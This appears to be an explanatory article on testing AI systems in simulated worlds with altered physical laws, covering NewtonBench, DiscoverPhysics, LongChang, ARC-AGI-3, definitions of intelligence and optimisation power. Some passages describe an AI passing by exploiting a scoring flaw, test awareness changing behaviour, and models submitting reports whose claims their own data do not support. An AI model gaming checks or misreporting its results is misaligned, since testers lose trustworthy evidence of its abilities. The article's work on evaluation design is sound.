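# Testing an AI's intelligence in worlds with unfamiliar physics

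## What the trial is meant to find out

An unfamiliar-physics trial tests an AI's intelligence in a simulated world where at least one law of nature differs from ours. Such a law is called an altered law. The testers do not tell the AI how the world differs. They try to judge from its behaviour whether it can work out something it did not already know.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, describe a virtual room in which heavier objects fall more slowly. A falling object accelerates at g₀ × √(m₀/m), where g₀ is the familiar 9.81, m is the object's mass and m₀ is a reference mass of 1. A ball of mass 4 therefore accelerates at half the ordinary rate. Yang and colleagues set no task in this room. Suppose a tester asks an AI of unknown make to release a ball of mass 1 and a ball of mass 4 at the same moment so that they land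 together. Under ordinary physics, without air resistance, both balls should start from the same height, but in this room the heavy ball has to start at half the height of the light one. The AI places it there, and the balls land together.

### Rival explanations of the success

The tester hopes that the AI reasoned its way to the height. In that case, it dropped both balls from equal heights, saw the heavier one land later, repeated the drop with other masses, and used the pattern it found to calculate the height. But the landing would look the same if the AI had succeeded through recall, luck, blind search, a flaw in the simulation, or help from its designers.

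The usual worry with physics tests is that a model may recall the answers instead of working them out. Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026) point in *DiscoverPhysics* to GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions on which experts with doctorates score 65 to 74% and the best language models now score above 90%. They take such scores as evidence of what a model has learned about known science, not of what it could discover. Rewriting the questions may not help much, because a model given a known law in a new form may remember the original and ignore the data, as Zheng, Tam and colleagues (2025) warn in *NewtonBench*. The textbook answer fails in the falling room, where the heavy ball takes about 1.4 times as long to land as the light one from the same height. But Yang and colleagues printed the altered law in their paper, so a system trained on that paper might recall the law and produce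 the right height without dropping anything.

When there are few choices, an AI can succeed by luck. Suppose the light ball hangs at ten bricks (the room's unit of length) and the heavy one can go at any whole number of bricks from one to ten. A random guess is right one time in ten, and an AI that tries every height needs at most ten drops. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, note that trying a vast number of solutions may eventually work without much intelligence. They also give an example of "dumb luck". A questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "yes or no?" at each, and the player wins the note by saying "yes". Any sensible player soon says "yes" every time, but in the thirteenth round, without warning, a player who says "yes" is shot. Someone not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might say "no" and live. A single good outcome is therefore weak evidence of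 intelligence. In the falling room, the tester could make a lucky success less likely by providing a ball of a new mass, letting the AI set the height to a tenth of a brick and allowing only one drop. A random guess would then succeed about once in a hundred. Optimisation power measures, in bits, how unlikely it is that chance would produce an outcome at least as good as the one achieved.

In practice, too, a model can give the right answer in a report that its experiments don't fully support. Yang and colleagues ran 12 language models through their rooms and had another model judge the reports. Claude Opus 5 identified the altered law in 16.7% of its runs, but none of its reports passed the check for whether the recorded experiments supported the claims. Some of those correct answers may have been lucky guesses, but the check covers every claim in a report, so others may have been sound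 inferences in reports that made unsupported claims elsewhere.

A simulator exploit is a success gained from a flaw in the simulation or the scoring. Suppose the scoring code checks only that both balls touch the floor at the same instant. An AI could pass by setting both balls on the floor before the start, without learning anything about falling. A simulator exploit is one kind of shortcut, which is any way to get a good score without using the ability being tested.

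Finally, the intelligence behind a good result may be that of the people who built the system. They may have trained it on thousands of similar rooms, or written a rule for falling objects into the software around it. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC series of AI tests, says that unlimited prior knowledge or training data allows developers to "buy" skill for a system, which hides how well the system generalises. Legg and Hutter give the example of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. If the rules of chess changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it. A tester who knows nothing of the AI's history cannot check what its makers supplied, so the main protection is to test it in a world they could not have prepared for.

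More than one of these explanations can apply to the same run. Test awareness, an AI's recognition that it is being tested, complicates all of them because it may change how the AI behaves.

### What makes a solution obvious

A solution is obvious here if recall, luck or a simple search would also have produced it, so the same solution can be obvious to one solver and a discovery for another. Equal heights are obvious to anyone who remembers school physics, but not to a small child. Legg and Hutter make a similar distinction when they compare children with adults. They argue that dealing with a hard problem immediately is a matter of experience, while intelligence shows in how quickly someone learns to deal with it. *PhysGym*, a set of interactive physics problems, lets researchers vary how much prior knowledge the AI receives and see how its performance changes.

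Altering a physical law removes the solver's advantage from prior knowledge only if the change makes the memorised answer wrong. If gravity in the room were half as strong, the two balls would still fall side by side, equal heights would still be the correct answer, and a system that had memorised the textbook would pass. In *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) require tests of adaptation to rule this out. They do not count new settings inside a familiar structure as novel; the rules, the properties of objects or the goals have to be unknown, hidden or changing.

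The AI always keeps some of its head start. It still knows what mass is, how to vary one thing at a time, and that physical laws often involve powers and roots. A human physicist would know the same things, so it would be odd to call using them cheating. But the AI should not already know the answer for this particular room.

One drawback of unfamiliar physics is that it makes textbook knowledge a source of error. An AI that knows a lot of physics may therefore do worse than one with weaker expectations, and its failure may reflect an assumption it didn't drop more than an inability to reason. Ying and colleagues would probably consider that a fair result, because they treat deciding which old knowledge still applies as part of adapting to a new world. They cite research in which people learn to act effectively in environments that violate basic physical properties.

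### Two definitions of intelligence

Two definitions lie behind most tests of this kind. Legg and Hutter's starts from the idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They turn it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- π is the agent, which chooses each action on the basis of everything it has observed, received and done so far.
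- μ is an environment. Given the same history, it fixes the probability of each possible next observation and reward. The falling room, together with its task, is one environment.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A trillion zeros in a row have low complexity, because a short loop prints them; a long irregular string has high complexity.
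- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment in the sum. Each extra bit of description halves it, so an environment that takes three more bits to describe counts for one eighth as much.
- Υ(π), the result, is the agent's universal intelligence.

Υ is average performance over all computable environments, with simpler ones weighted more. The environments need weights because there are infinitely many of them and they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter favour simple ones because they regard Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits, as part of intelligence. For example, most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10 and would consider that a better answer than 58, even though a fourth-degree polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next.

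Under this definition, a trial should use many different worlds, most of them with altered laws that are short to state, because a single world is only one term in an infinite sum. Deep Blue would score very low on Υ despite its skill at chess, and Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations. They also distinguish complexity from difficulty, since an environment with complex physics can still give the full reward whatever the agent does. A tester who alters gravity should therefore check that random behaviour fails before calling the task hard. No trial can measure Υ exactly, because K is not computable, and a real set of worlds gives at best a rough approximation.

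The other definition comes from the AI researcher François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires new skills, and skills it already has do not count. His full wording, which ARC Prize reproduces, relates that efficiency to a scope of tasks, priors (what the system has before it starts), experience (the practice it gets), and generalization difficulty (roughly, how far the new tasks are from anything the system has met).

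The two definitions differ on whether preparation matters. Two AIs might both land the balls together on the first scored attempt, one after six practice drops and no earlier experience of altered physics, the other after training in a million similar rooms. Legg and Hutter's formula has no term for what happened before the test, so both AIs get the same credit in this room, whereas under Chollet's definition the first gets much more.

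A test in Chollet's spirit has to control for the knowledge and experience a system starts with. His benchmark, ARC, uses an explicit list of priors chosen to be as close as possible to those people are born with, so that humans and machines can start roughly level. The test should also use tasks the developers did not anticipate, and the score should depend on the number of actions as well as the outcome. Chollet's measure is hard to apply to an unknown AI because it requires facts about the system's past that the tester may never get, whereas Legg and Hutter's requires only the system's behaviour. Keeping the test worlds secret partly makes up for not having those facts.

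### An early proposal

Johnston (2010) proposed a similar test in *The Toy Box Problem (and a Preliminary Solution)*, well before today's language models. A robot is given a box of toys it has never seen and time to play with them. It must then predict how they will respond to new handling and how unseen toys made of similar materials will behave, and put everything back in the box without breaking anything. Johnston set out four levels of environment, from a flat virtual world to the unrestricted real one, and four levels of toy, from simple solids and liquids to electronic devices.

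The toys are strange but the physics is ordinary, and Johnston wanted the virtual worlds to stay as close as possible to the physical one. He recognized that a robot with thorough built-in knowledge of everyday physics might manage the easier toys by identifying them, with no real learning. His own system, Comirit, had a large head start of this kind. It already contained Newton's laws of motion and Hooke's law for springs. To understand a new toy, it only had to estimate hidden values such as density and stiffness, but its built-in laws would be wrong in the falling room.

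### The current tests and their vocabulary

Four recent benchmarks supply most of the evidence on how AI systems cope with hidden rules.

- NewtonBench, by Zheng and colleagues, consists of 324 tasks built from 108 altered versions of 12 known physical laws, and the AI has to recover each changed equation by running experiments.
- DiscoverPhysics, by Wiemann and colleagues, has 22 worlds of moving particles under unusual forces, which the AI must explain both in words and in code.
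- LongChang, by Yang and colleagues, is the source of the falling room and offers 14 scenes with one altered law each, plus one with ordinary physics, for the AI to explore without any assigned task.
- ARC-AGI-3, which the paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduces, uses abstract games on a coloured grid and does not alter physical laws, but the AI has to discover the rules and even the goal of each game.

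In all four, the AI is an agent, meaning it acts, sees the result and acts again. A program called the simulator computes those results. In DiscoverPhysics, the simulator uses the hidden law to calculate the force between each pair of particles, moves the particles accordingly and repeats this for the next instant. The agent sees only the particles' positions and velocities.

The harness is the software around a model during a test. According to *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026), an experimental study on ARC-AGI-3, it controls the model's context and memory, provides tools, organises planning and determines how often the model is called. A harness that tabulates every drop in the falling room would help a model that loses track of its results, and the success would then be due to both the model and the harness.

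A baseline is a simple method, such as random action or exhaustive search, that testers run on the same task for comparison. Wiemann and colleagues use a partial baseline, in which experiments are chosen at random but the AI still interprets the data. The two strongest models did better when they chose their own experiments. The open-source models did about equally well either way, which suggests that their choice of experiments contributed little.

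Testers keep some worlds private so that developers can't prepare a system for them. Wiemann and colleagues published 11 of their 22 worlds and withheld the rest. *Schema* (2026), which evaluates a program-writing agent on ARC-AGI-3, reports that the benchmark has 25 public games, 55 semi-private games that only the organisers run, and 55 private games for competition.

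## Building a world with unfamiliar laws

The designer of a test first decides how far its world should depart from real physics. The falling room changes one equation. Other worlds keep every real law and only rearrange the objects, and some replace physics with invented rules. The further a world is from ours, the less an AI can rely on memory, but the harder it is to tell what success there implies about the AI's abilities in the real world.

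### From familiar physics to invented rules

The smallest departure from a familiar world is to keep its physical laws and rearrange the objects. In the Virtual Tools game (Allen, Smith and Tenenbaum, 2020), the player picks one of three tools and places it in a two-dimensional scene to achieve a goal, such as knocking a ball into a container. In PHYRE (Bakhtin and colleagues, 2019), the AI adds one or two balls to a similar scene so that two particular objects end up touching. Phy-Q (Xue and colleagues, 2023) uses levels in the style of the video game Angry Birds.

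All three test whether a player can foresee a chain of collisions and plan around it. But gravity and collisions work as usual, so an AI with a good built-in model of everyday physics can try out placements in that model and has no law to discover. An AI may not even need a model of physics, because the puzzles in PHYRE and Phy-Q come from templates, and it can learn a trick that works for one template. Both benchmarks therefore test AIs separately on new puzzles from templates they have practised and on puzzles from templates they have never seen.

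If a world changes only a constant, an AI can measure the new value and use it in the textbook formula it remembers. For example, if gravity is half as strong, a ball thrown at the same speed and angle flies twice as far, so a single throw is enough to work out the new value. Wiemann and colleagues criticize earlier interactive physics tests for mostly offering known laws with shifted parameters, which left the conceptual part of discovery largely untested. But what counts as a parameter depends partly on the solver. For an AI that already writes gravity as 1/rⁿ, an exponent of 1.5 instead of 2 is just another number to fit.

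Changing a law's equation means the formula an AI remembers is wrong, but the AI may still recover the familiar part of the law and stop there. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), this happened with the Beer–Lambert law, which relates the light a solution absorbs to its concentration and the length of the light's path. All 14 models recovered the published form of the law, but none recovered the full hidden one. A designer can also combine familiar parts into equations that nobody used while developing the test, as *ALDER* (2026) does in a set of 60 cases. An agent that had only one attempt at the equation recovered the right function in 43.3% of them, and one that could revise its proposal did so in 75%. Knowing the parts evidently helped, but many of the combinations took more than one attempt.

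A world can also hide entities or conditions, so that the AI doesn't know what the law depends on. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) points out that NewtonBench does give the AI this information. An AI looking for the altered law of gravitation, for example, receives two masses and a distance, and only has to work out how the force depends on them. DiscoverPhysics withholds more. According to *EvoSCM* (2026), its public worlds include invisible sources of force, hidden particle types, preferred directions in space and forces that change with time. If the pull on a ball doubled every ten seconds, an AI that ran the same drop twice would get two different results, and it couldn't fit both with a formula that included mass and height but not time. Memory can still help a little, because scientists have often inferred unseen causes. Astronomers found Neptune, for instance, after Uranus strayed from its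 predicted orbit. But the AI can't know from memory which hidden cause a particular world has.

Wholly abstract rules are the furthest from ordinary physics. The games of *ARC-AGI-3* contain no numbers, letters, recognisable pictures or conventions such as green meaning "go". The developers keep each game's informal name secret because it could reveal the goal, and they try to avoid similarities with existing video games. The games may still draw on intuitive ideas of gravity, momentum and bouncing.

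Most of the evidence below concerns altered equations, because they test whether an AI can give up a belief that turns out to be false. An abstract world hardly tests this, since the AI starts with few firm beliefs about it.

### Telling one force law from another

Suppose two bodies attract each other with a force of 1,000 units at distance 1, and the hidden law is that the force falls as 1/r^1.5, where r is the distance. Newton's law has 1/r². The AI sees only the readings and has to choose between candidate laws:

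| Distance | Newton's 1/r² | Hidden law, 1/r^1.5 | Exponential through the first two readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 250 | 354 | 354 |
| 4 | 62.5 | 125 | 44 |

The reading at distance 1 fits all the candidate laws. Doubling the distance divides the force by 2^1.5, or about 2.83, where Newton's law would divide it by 4, so the second reading rules out Newton's law. The two readings don't establish the right law, because they also fit an exponential law in which each added unit of distance divides the force by 2.83.

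A third reading at distance 4 separates the two candidates. Under the hidden law, the force there is 4^1.5 = 8 times weaker than at distance 1. Under the exponential, which shrinks by a factor of 2.83 with each unit of distance, it is 22.6 times weaker. The AI should therefore measure where the surviving candidates disagree most. At distance 1.1, they predict nearly the same force. Three readings still can't prove the law, since a more elaborate formula can pass through any three points. Predicting a new reading in advance is a better check. If 1/r^1.5 is right, the force at distance 9 will be exactly 1/27 of the force at distance 1.

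This law is one of NewtonBench's altered laws of gravitation. Zheng and colleagues describe how GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, failed to find it. The model measured the force at distances 4, 8, 16 and 32, among others. Its first two readings, 3.337 and 1.180 hundred-thousandths, already had the ratio 2.83, but it could not calculate precisely enough to identify the exponent and submitted the inverse-square law. When the researchers gave the model a tool for running code, it compared its data with the inverse-square law, found a mismatch, tried 71 exponents between 0.5 and 4, and identified the exponent as 1.5.

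### How NewtonBench makes its laws

Zheng and colleagues started from 12 textbook laws, among them Newton's law of gravitation, Hooke's law for springs, Snell's law for the bending of light and the law of radioactive decay. They represent each law as an expression tree, a diagram in which the variables and numbers are the leaves and the operations that combine them, such as multiplication or a square root, are the branching points. A mutation changes an operation or a number in the tree. One series of mutations of the law of gravitation runs as follows:

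- Original: F = G · m₁m₂ / r²
- Easy: F = G′ · m₁m₂ / r^1.5
- Medium: F = G′ · (m₁m₂)² / r^1.5
- Hard: F = G′ · (m₁ + m₂)² / r^1.5

An easy law is one or two mutations away from the original law, a medium law is one or two away from an easy one, and a hard law is one or two away from a medium one.

Mutations make a law's units inconsistent. In the original law, G has units of newtons × metres² / kilograms², which cancel the other metres and kilograms in the formula and leave a force in newtons. With r^1.5 in the denominator, the metres no longer cancel. Zheng and colleagues therefore give the new constant G′ units of newtons × metres^1.5 / kilograms², and in the medium law, where the product of the masses is squared, newtons × metres^1.5 / kilograms⁴. Every law in the set has to contain at least one constant whose units can be adjusted in this way.

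Each textbook law has three such series, which gives nine altered laws for each textbook law and 108 in all. Three of the researchers with expertise in physics chose the mutations by hand. Their guidelines forbid new variables, mutations that undo earlier ones, and pairs of mutations that a single one could replace. They also call for mutations that make a law more complex, although one of the easy laws of gravitation drops the second mass.

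Every altered law appears in three settings, for a total of 324 tasks. In the most basic setting, the AI sets the law's inputs and reads its output. In the other two, a simple system and a complex one, the law is only one of the steps, and the AI sees only the final output. For the speed of sound, the simple system is a chamber of gas with a wall at a distance the AI chooses. The AI sends out a pulse and learns how long the echo takes. Using the known equation that the time equals twice the distance divided by the speed, it can calculate the speed from each reading and then look for the law behind it. Simple systems contain an average of 1.75 such known equations, and complex systems contain 2.42. The AI gets up to ten rounds of experiments and can test up to 20 combinations of inputs in each.

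### The two scores

Symbolic accuracy is the share of runs in which the AI submits an equation of the right form. The equation can have the wrong values for constants such as G′, because these are hard to determine exactly from data. Exponents must match exactly, so 2.02 is wrong where the law has 2. The score therefore can't show whether an AI noticed a changed constant.

The same law can take many algebraic forms, so Zheng and colleagues use a language model as a judge to grade another model's answers. They compared candidate judges with human experts on 120 pairs of equations. The best two, including the one they adopted, agreed with the experts on 118 pairs (98.3%). One of GPT-4.1's two errors as a judge was to accept a base-10 logarithm in place of a natural logarithm. *Explore, Then Commit* (2026) cautions that the score records what a judge accepted and does not prove that two equations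 are equivalent.

The other score measures how well the submitted law predicts. It is the root mean squared logarithmic error over 5,000 fresh inputs:

RMSLE = √( (1/N) · Σ (log(ŷ + 1) − log(y + 1))² )

Here y is the true value, ŷ is the prediction and N is the number of inputs. A perfect law scores 0. Because of the logarithms, the score depends on the ratio of the prediction to the true value when both are large, so predicting 200 when the truth is 100 raises the score about as much as predicting two million when the truth is one million. When the values are far below 1, the added 1 outweighs them, and a prediction that is ten times too large barely raises the score. *Explore, Then Commit* identifies further weaknesses in the scoring code, which ignores the sign of a prediction and can leave out inputs for which the submitted law gives no defined value, so a law that fails on some inputs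 may still score well.

Measuring both prediction error and symbolic accuracy shows whether an AI has found the law or only a formula that makes similar predictions. PySR, a conventional program that evolves equations to fit data, matched the reasoning models on prediction error in the simplest setting but scored well below all of them on symbolic accuracy.

### What the models could do

GPT-5, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, did best of the 11 models that Zheng and colleagues tested, with a symbolic accuracy of 75.9% overall. Its scores varied greatly with the difficulty of the law and the setting:

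| Altered law | Law alone | Simple system | Complex system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90.3% | 92.4% | 72.9% |
| Medium | 90.3% | 81.9% | 63.2% |
| Hard | 87.5% | 64.6% | 40.3% |

GPT-5's score fell from 90.3% in the easiest setting to 40.3% in the hardest. A hard law alone lowered the score by only 2.8 points, while an easy law in a complex system lowered it by 17.4, and the two difficulties together lowered it by 50. Plausibly, GPT-5 could recognise an odd pattern in clean readings but often failed when it first had to reconstruct those readings from indirect ones. A low score in a complicated world may therefore reflect the complexity of the system around the law more than the difficulty of the law itself. Google's Gemini-2.5-pro fell further, from 96.5% to 16.7%, and no other model reached 6% in the hardest setting.

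When Zheng and colleagues added random errors to the readings given to GPT-5-mini, a smaller version of GPT-5, even the lowest noise level, 0.0001, cut its symbolic accuracy by 12 to 16%. Higher levels cut it further, but its prediction error barely changed. With the force law, for example, this can happen if the ratio between the readings at distances 1 and 2 is 1% too high. The exponent then comes out as 1.51 instead of 1.5, and the judge would reject the law even though its predictions would be nearly perfect. An AI could round to 1.5 on the assumption that laws have tidy exponents, but some of NewtonBench's hard laws have exponents such as 3/7 or the number e, about 2.718. Measuring over a wider range works better, because the same 1% error between distances 1 and 1,000 shifts the exponent by only about 0.0014.

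The tool for running code helped weak models and hurt strong ones. It raised GPT-4.1's score from 5.8% to 18.9%, because that model's main weakness was arithmetic. Gemini-2.5-flash dropped from 50.6% to 40.9% and GPT-5-mini from 53.1% to 48.1%. GPT-5 lost 2.6 points, which is little more than the spread between repeated runs.

Zheng and colleagues think that the stronger models used code to refine the first formula that looked promising, and so stopped considering others. In one task, the heat needed to warm an object was proportional to c^2.5, where c is its specific heat, while in the textbook law it is proportional to c. Without code, Gemini-2.5-flash worked through the readings by hand, noticed how fast the heat grew with c and deduced the exponent. With code, it tested one whole-number variation after another, ran out of turns and submitted the textbook law, which didn't fit the data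 it had already collected. The researchers also counted words in the models' reasoning. When Gemini-2.5-flash could run code even once, words such as "alternatively" and "what if" became much rarer relative to words such as "confirm" and "verify". The researchers call this suggestive evidence, not proof of a cause, and word counts are a rough measure of how widely a model is thinking.

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, report scores for three newer ones. With a basic harness, Muse-Glimmer-30B scored 66.5% overall, falling from 94.4% in the easiest setting to 12.5% in the hardest. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite scored 46.6% overall and Gemini-3.7-Flash 37.7%, and both stayed below 8% in the hardest setting. A harness that made the model record each hypothesis with the evidence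 for and against it raised Muse-Glimmer-30B to 72.1% overall, but only to 16.7% in the hardest setting. These are small models, so their scores are weak evidence of what the strongest systems of 2026 could do, but they suggest that the steep fall with difficulty was not limited to the older models.

Yu and colleagues also classified the failures of Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Its most common error on NewtonBench was making a claim its own data didn't support. In about a quarter of the failures, it recognised that the evidence conflicted with its hypothesis but kept the hypothesis.

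### Relevance, scale and memorisation

Zheng and colleagues argue that earlier tests of law discovery had to give up one of three things: relevance to real science, a large number of problems, or resistance to memorisation. Obscure real laws are relevant and hard to recall, but there are few of them. The two such tests they list have four and five problems. Rewriting well-known laws produces more problems, but an AI may remember the originals. Randomly generated equations are unlimited and impossible to recall, but they correspond to nothing in nature.

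The researchers have direct evidence that rewriting known laws is a weak defence against recall. LSR-Transform is a set of 111 problems that present known laws in unusual forms, for instance by asking for a quantity that the textbook treats as given. The researchers described the problems to several models but showed them no data. GPT-4.1 still found the right equation 35.1% of the time and OpenAI's o4-mini 34.2%, compared with 2.1% for GPT-3.5-turbo, a much older model. In one problem, o4-mini had to find the mass needed to store a given energy in an oscillating system. It recalled the formula for the energy, averaged it over one cycle and solved for the mass, which took some skill in algebra but no discovery. The comparison with the older model suggests that rewriting offers less protection as models improve.

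The same experiment gave a different result on NewtonBench, where all three models tested scored zero, even after a hint that the law differed from the real one. Asked to guess an altered law of gravitation, GPT-4.1 changed the exponent on distance to 3. The correct answer squared the product of the masses and had a distance exponent of 1.5.

This is good evidence that the models could not recite the answers, but their memory may still have helped once they had data. An easy law is one or two changes away from a textbook law, so an AI that remembers the original has a short list of alternatives to try. The 108 laws are also public now, so newer models may have been trained on them.

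NewtonBench's claim to have escaped the trade-off is only partly convincing. Its laws are harder to recall than rewritten ones, but experts had to choose each one by hand, which limits how many there can be. Some also look little like anything a physicist would propose. For example, one of the altered optical laws makes the brightness of light proportional to (sin²θ / cos³θ)^e.

### Requirements for a usable world

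A world needs enough regularity for the AI to learn it. If the force at each distance came from a table of random numbers, the AI could not predict the next reading from any number of earlier ones. Designers usually keep most of the world ordinary, as Yang and colleagues do in LongChang. They leave one room unaltered as a control to catch false claims of altered laws. In ARC-AGI-3, the first level of each game is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

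Mutating an equation can make it physically implausible. Zheng and colleagues grade their laws by plausibility and consider about two thirds of them admissible. A smaller group breaks a basic symmetry, as when the force between two bodies depends on only one of the masses. The rest have worse defects, such as values that go to infinity. Under one of these laws, the heat needed to warm an object grows without limit as the temperature change approaches zero. An AI that rejected such a law as absurd would be marked wrong despite using good physical judgement.

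The designer also has to show that the task has a solution the AI can reach. Zheng and colleagues prove this, assuming that readings are free of noise and that the AI can set the hidden law's inputs and work backwards from the final output to the law's own output. The AI can then recover direct readings of the law, as in the case of the echo. They also assume that the law belongs to a finite family of possible forms, and that some finite set of inputs distinguishes all the forms, whatever the values of their constants. Once the AI has readings at those inputs, only one form fits, and the readings also determine its constants.

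The proof depends heavily on its last assumption and sets no limit on how many readings the AI needs, so it doesn't show that the 200 a model may take are enough. It also doesn't cover noisy readings. ARC-AGI-3's developers test their games on people instead. Ten members of the public try each game, and it qualifies only if at least two of them independently complete every level without having seen the game before. If too few succeed, the developers watch recordings to see where players got stuck, then revise the game. This shows that a person can solve the task in a reasonable time, which the proof does not. Testing NewtonBench this way would be harder because participants would need to know a lot of mathematics.

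Finally, the worlds must differ enough that solving one doesn't amount to solving them all. ARC-AGI-3's developers test this by asking whether a single program could solve two games while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions placed end to end. If so, the games are probably too similar. Suppose each game has a 200-line solution. The pair fails if one program of 200 lines or fewer can solve both, because the second game then adds nothing to the length of the solution. If the two solutions share 120 lines, the joint program has 280 lines, which is 30% shorter than the separate solutions' total of 400, so the pair passes despite the overlap. The test therefore catches only near-duplicates. It also depends on the programmer, since failing to find a short joint program doesn't prove that none exists.

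Many of NewtonBench's laws would probably fail this test. Taking logarithms turns any law of the form m₁ᵃ · m₂ᵇ / rᶜ into a sum, and one standard fitting program can then find a, b and c whatever their values, so it handles 1/r^1.5 the same way as 1/r³. DiscoverPhysics also has worlds with a common structure. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) describes an agent that builds on its work in nine of the 11 public worlds before it tries a tenth, "hubble". The researchers also withheld the eleventh, "ether", from the agent's preparation because, like "hubble", it combines a central force with an influence that acts everywhere.

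## Showing that luck and blind search would fail

Altered laws stop an AI from reciting the answer, but the AI may still find it by luck or blind search. Before testers conclude that an AI worked out a rule, they need to know how often a player that worked out nothing would have done as well.

### Measuring luck in bits

Optimisation power turns those odds into a number. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed it in two blog posts, *Optimization* (2008) and *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). The tester takes all the possible outcomes, ranks them by how good they are for the agent, and finds the share that are at least as good as the one the agent achieved. Minus the base-2 logarithm of that share is the optimisation power in bits:

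OP = −log₂ P(an outcome at least this good)

Optimisation power is −log₂ P, where P is the probability of getting an outcome at least as good by chance. In an example from *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), an agent gets the second-best of eight equally likely outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, so P is 1/4 and the optimisation power is 2 bits. Each extra bit halves the probability, and 20 bits correspond to about one chance in a million.

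According to *ARC-AGI-3*, random play wins the first level of a game called ls20 once in 355 tries, which corresponds to about 8.5 bits (log₂ 355). The developers' general limit for random play is one win in 10,000 tries, or about 13.3 bits.

These figures apply to a single try. A random player that gets 355 tries at the ls20 level has a 63% chance of winning at least once. If a random player wins a level once in 10,000 tries on average, it has about a 1% chance of winning at least once in 100 tries, so a success in those 100 tries is worth only 6.7 bits. Success on several levels is worth more, because the bits add up as long as luck on one level doesn't help with the next.

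A comment under *Measuring Optimization Power* objects that a tester has to consider how likely the outcome would be from a capable agent, as well as how unlikely it would be by chance. If a capable agent would complete the ls20 level half the time, a win is about 178 times as likely from such an agent as from a random one. But if any capable agent would have done far better, the result counts against the agent, even though chance would rarely have produced it.

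### Choosing the random player

*How to measure optimisation power* (2012), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, discusses what counts as a random try. The definition can greatly change how many bits a win is worth. Suppose a game shows eight objects on a grid of 64 × 64 cells, each object covers 16 cells, and the player wins by clicking three particular objects in the right order. A random player that clicks any of the 4,096 cells hits the right object one time in 256, so three correct clicks in a row are worth 24 bits. A random player that clicks only on objects is right one time in eight, so the same three clicks are worth 9 bits. Neither player knows anything about the rules, and the only difference between them is that the second can tell objects from background.

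One commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argues that choosing the default probabilities is the entire problem. Getting a taco is harder in a desert than in Berkeley, but expressing that difference in bits requires already knowing how likely a taco is in each place. Another commenter dislikes that the number of bits depends on what the observer knows. If someone can predict exactly what an agent will do, its success no longer looks improbable, although the agent has not changed.

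For a test of intelligence, this dependence is partly an advantage. Yudkowsky observes that people give little credit for "obvious" solutions, even ones a chimpanzee would struggle to find, because they take a certain level of intelligence for granted and measure from there. A tester can do the same by replacing the random player with the simplest solver that the AI ought to beat. If that solver completes the task one time in four, the AI's success is worth 2 bits relative to it, however likely random clicking is to succeed. The figure means little unless the tester also states which solver was used for comparison.

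### Improbable tasks with easy solutions

Random play can fail at a task that is trivial for a short program. A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* gives the example of writing ten million binary digits that are all the same. Only two strings qualify, all zeros and all ones, so success counts as 9,999,999 bits of optimization. Writing ten million digits that play as a pleasant song is much harder but counts as fewer bits, because far more strings qualify.

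Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy only because a person sees the short program at once. Someone who could only submit random strings and learn whether they passed would find it harder than the song. He concluded that how impressive a solution is depends on the solver as well as on optimisation power. He thus defended the definition but conceded that a large number of bits doesn't show that a task is hard for a computer, which is the point that matters to a tester.

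*How to measure optimisation power* gives a more exact version of the objection by comparing two problems. One is to find the number y that makes x + y equal to z. The other is to find which variables in a logical formula must be true for the formula to be true. If the sizes are chosen so that a random answer is equally likely to be right in both, the two problems count for the same number of bits. But subtraction solves the first immediately, while nobody knows a fast method that works for every case of the second.

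In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky proposes dividing optimisation power by the resources used, because he regards intelligence as efficient optimisation. His post *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008) quotes a similar definition from the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who counts time among the limited resources. Dividing by resources penalises exhaustive search, whose score falls as solutions become rarer. Finding a one-in-a-thousand solution by trying everything takes about 1,000 tries and yields 10 bits, or 0.01 bits per try. Finding a one-in-a-million solution yields twice as many bits but takes a thousand times as many tries, so the rate falls to 0.00002 bits per try.

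Without such a correction, exhaustive search would get the best possible score, as a commenter under the same post complained. Some participants in *How to measure optimisation power* thought the correction unnecessary because an agent that runs out of time achieves nothing and scores zero anyway. That works only if the tester fixes the limits in advance, because otherwise exhaustive search would get different scores when run for ten minutes and for ten years.

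Dividing by resources doesn't help with the string of identical digits, though. The program that writes it is short and fast, so division makes the result look even more impressive. A tester can catch that kind of task by running the simple program and seeing whether it succeeds. But such baselines catch only the simple methods that someone thought to try, so a careful tester would run several and also count the AI's actions.

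### How ARC-AGI-3 screens its games

ARC-AGI-3's developers put each game through a series of automatic checks before they accept it:

1. They confirm that the game loads and runs.
2. A random player takes up to 50,000 actions, and no level may fall to it by accident.
3. A longer run of 1,000,000 random actions repeats the check for every level after the tutorial.
4. Another 1,000,000 random actions across all levels look for crashes, malformed frames and inconsistent hidden values.
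5. The software replays recorded wins and losses to confirm that the same actions always give the same result.
6. A separate program maps the states that a player can reach and estimates how often random play would win.

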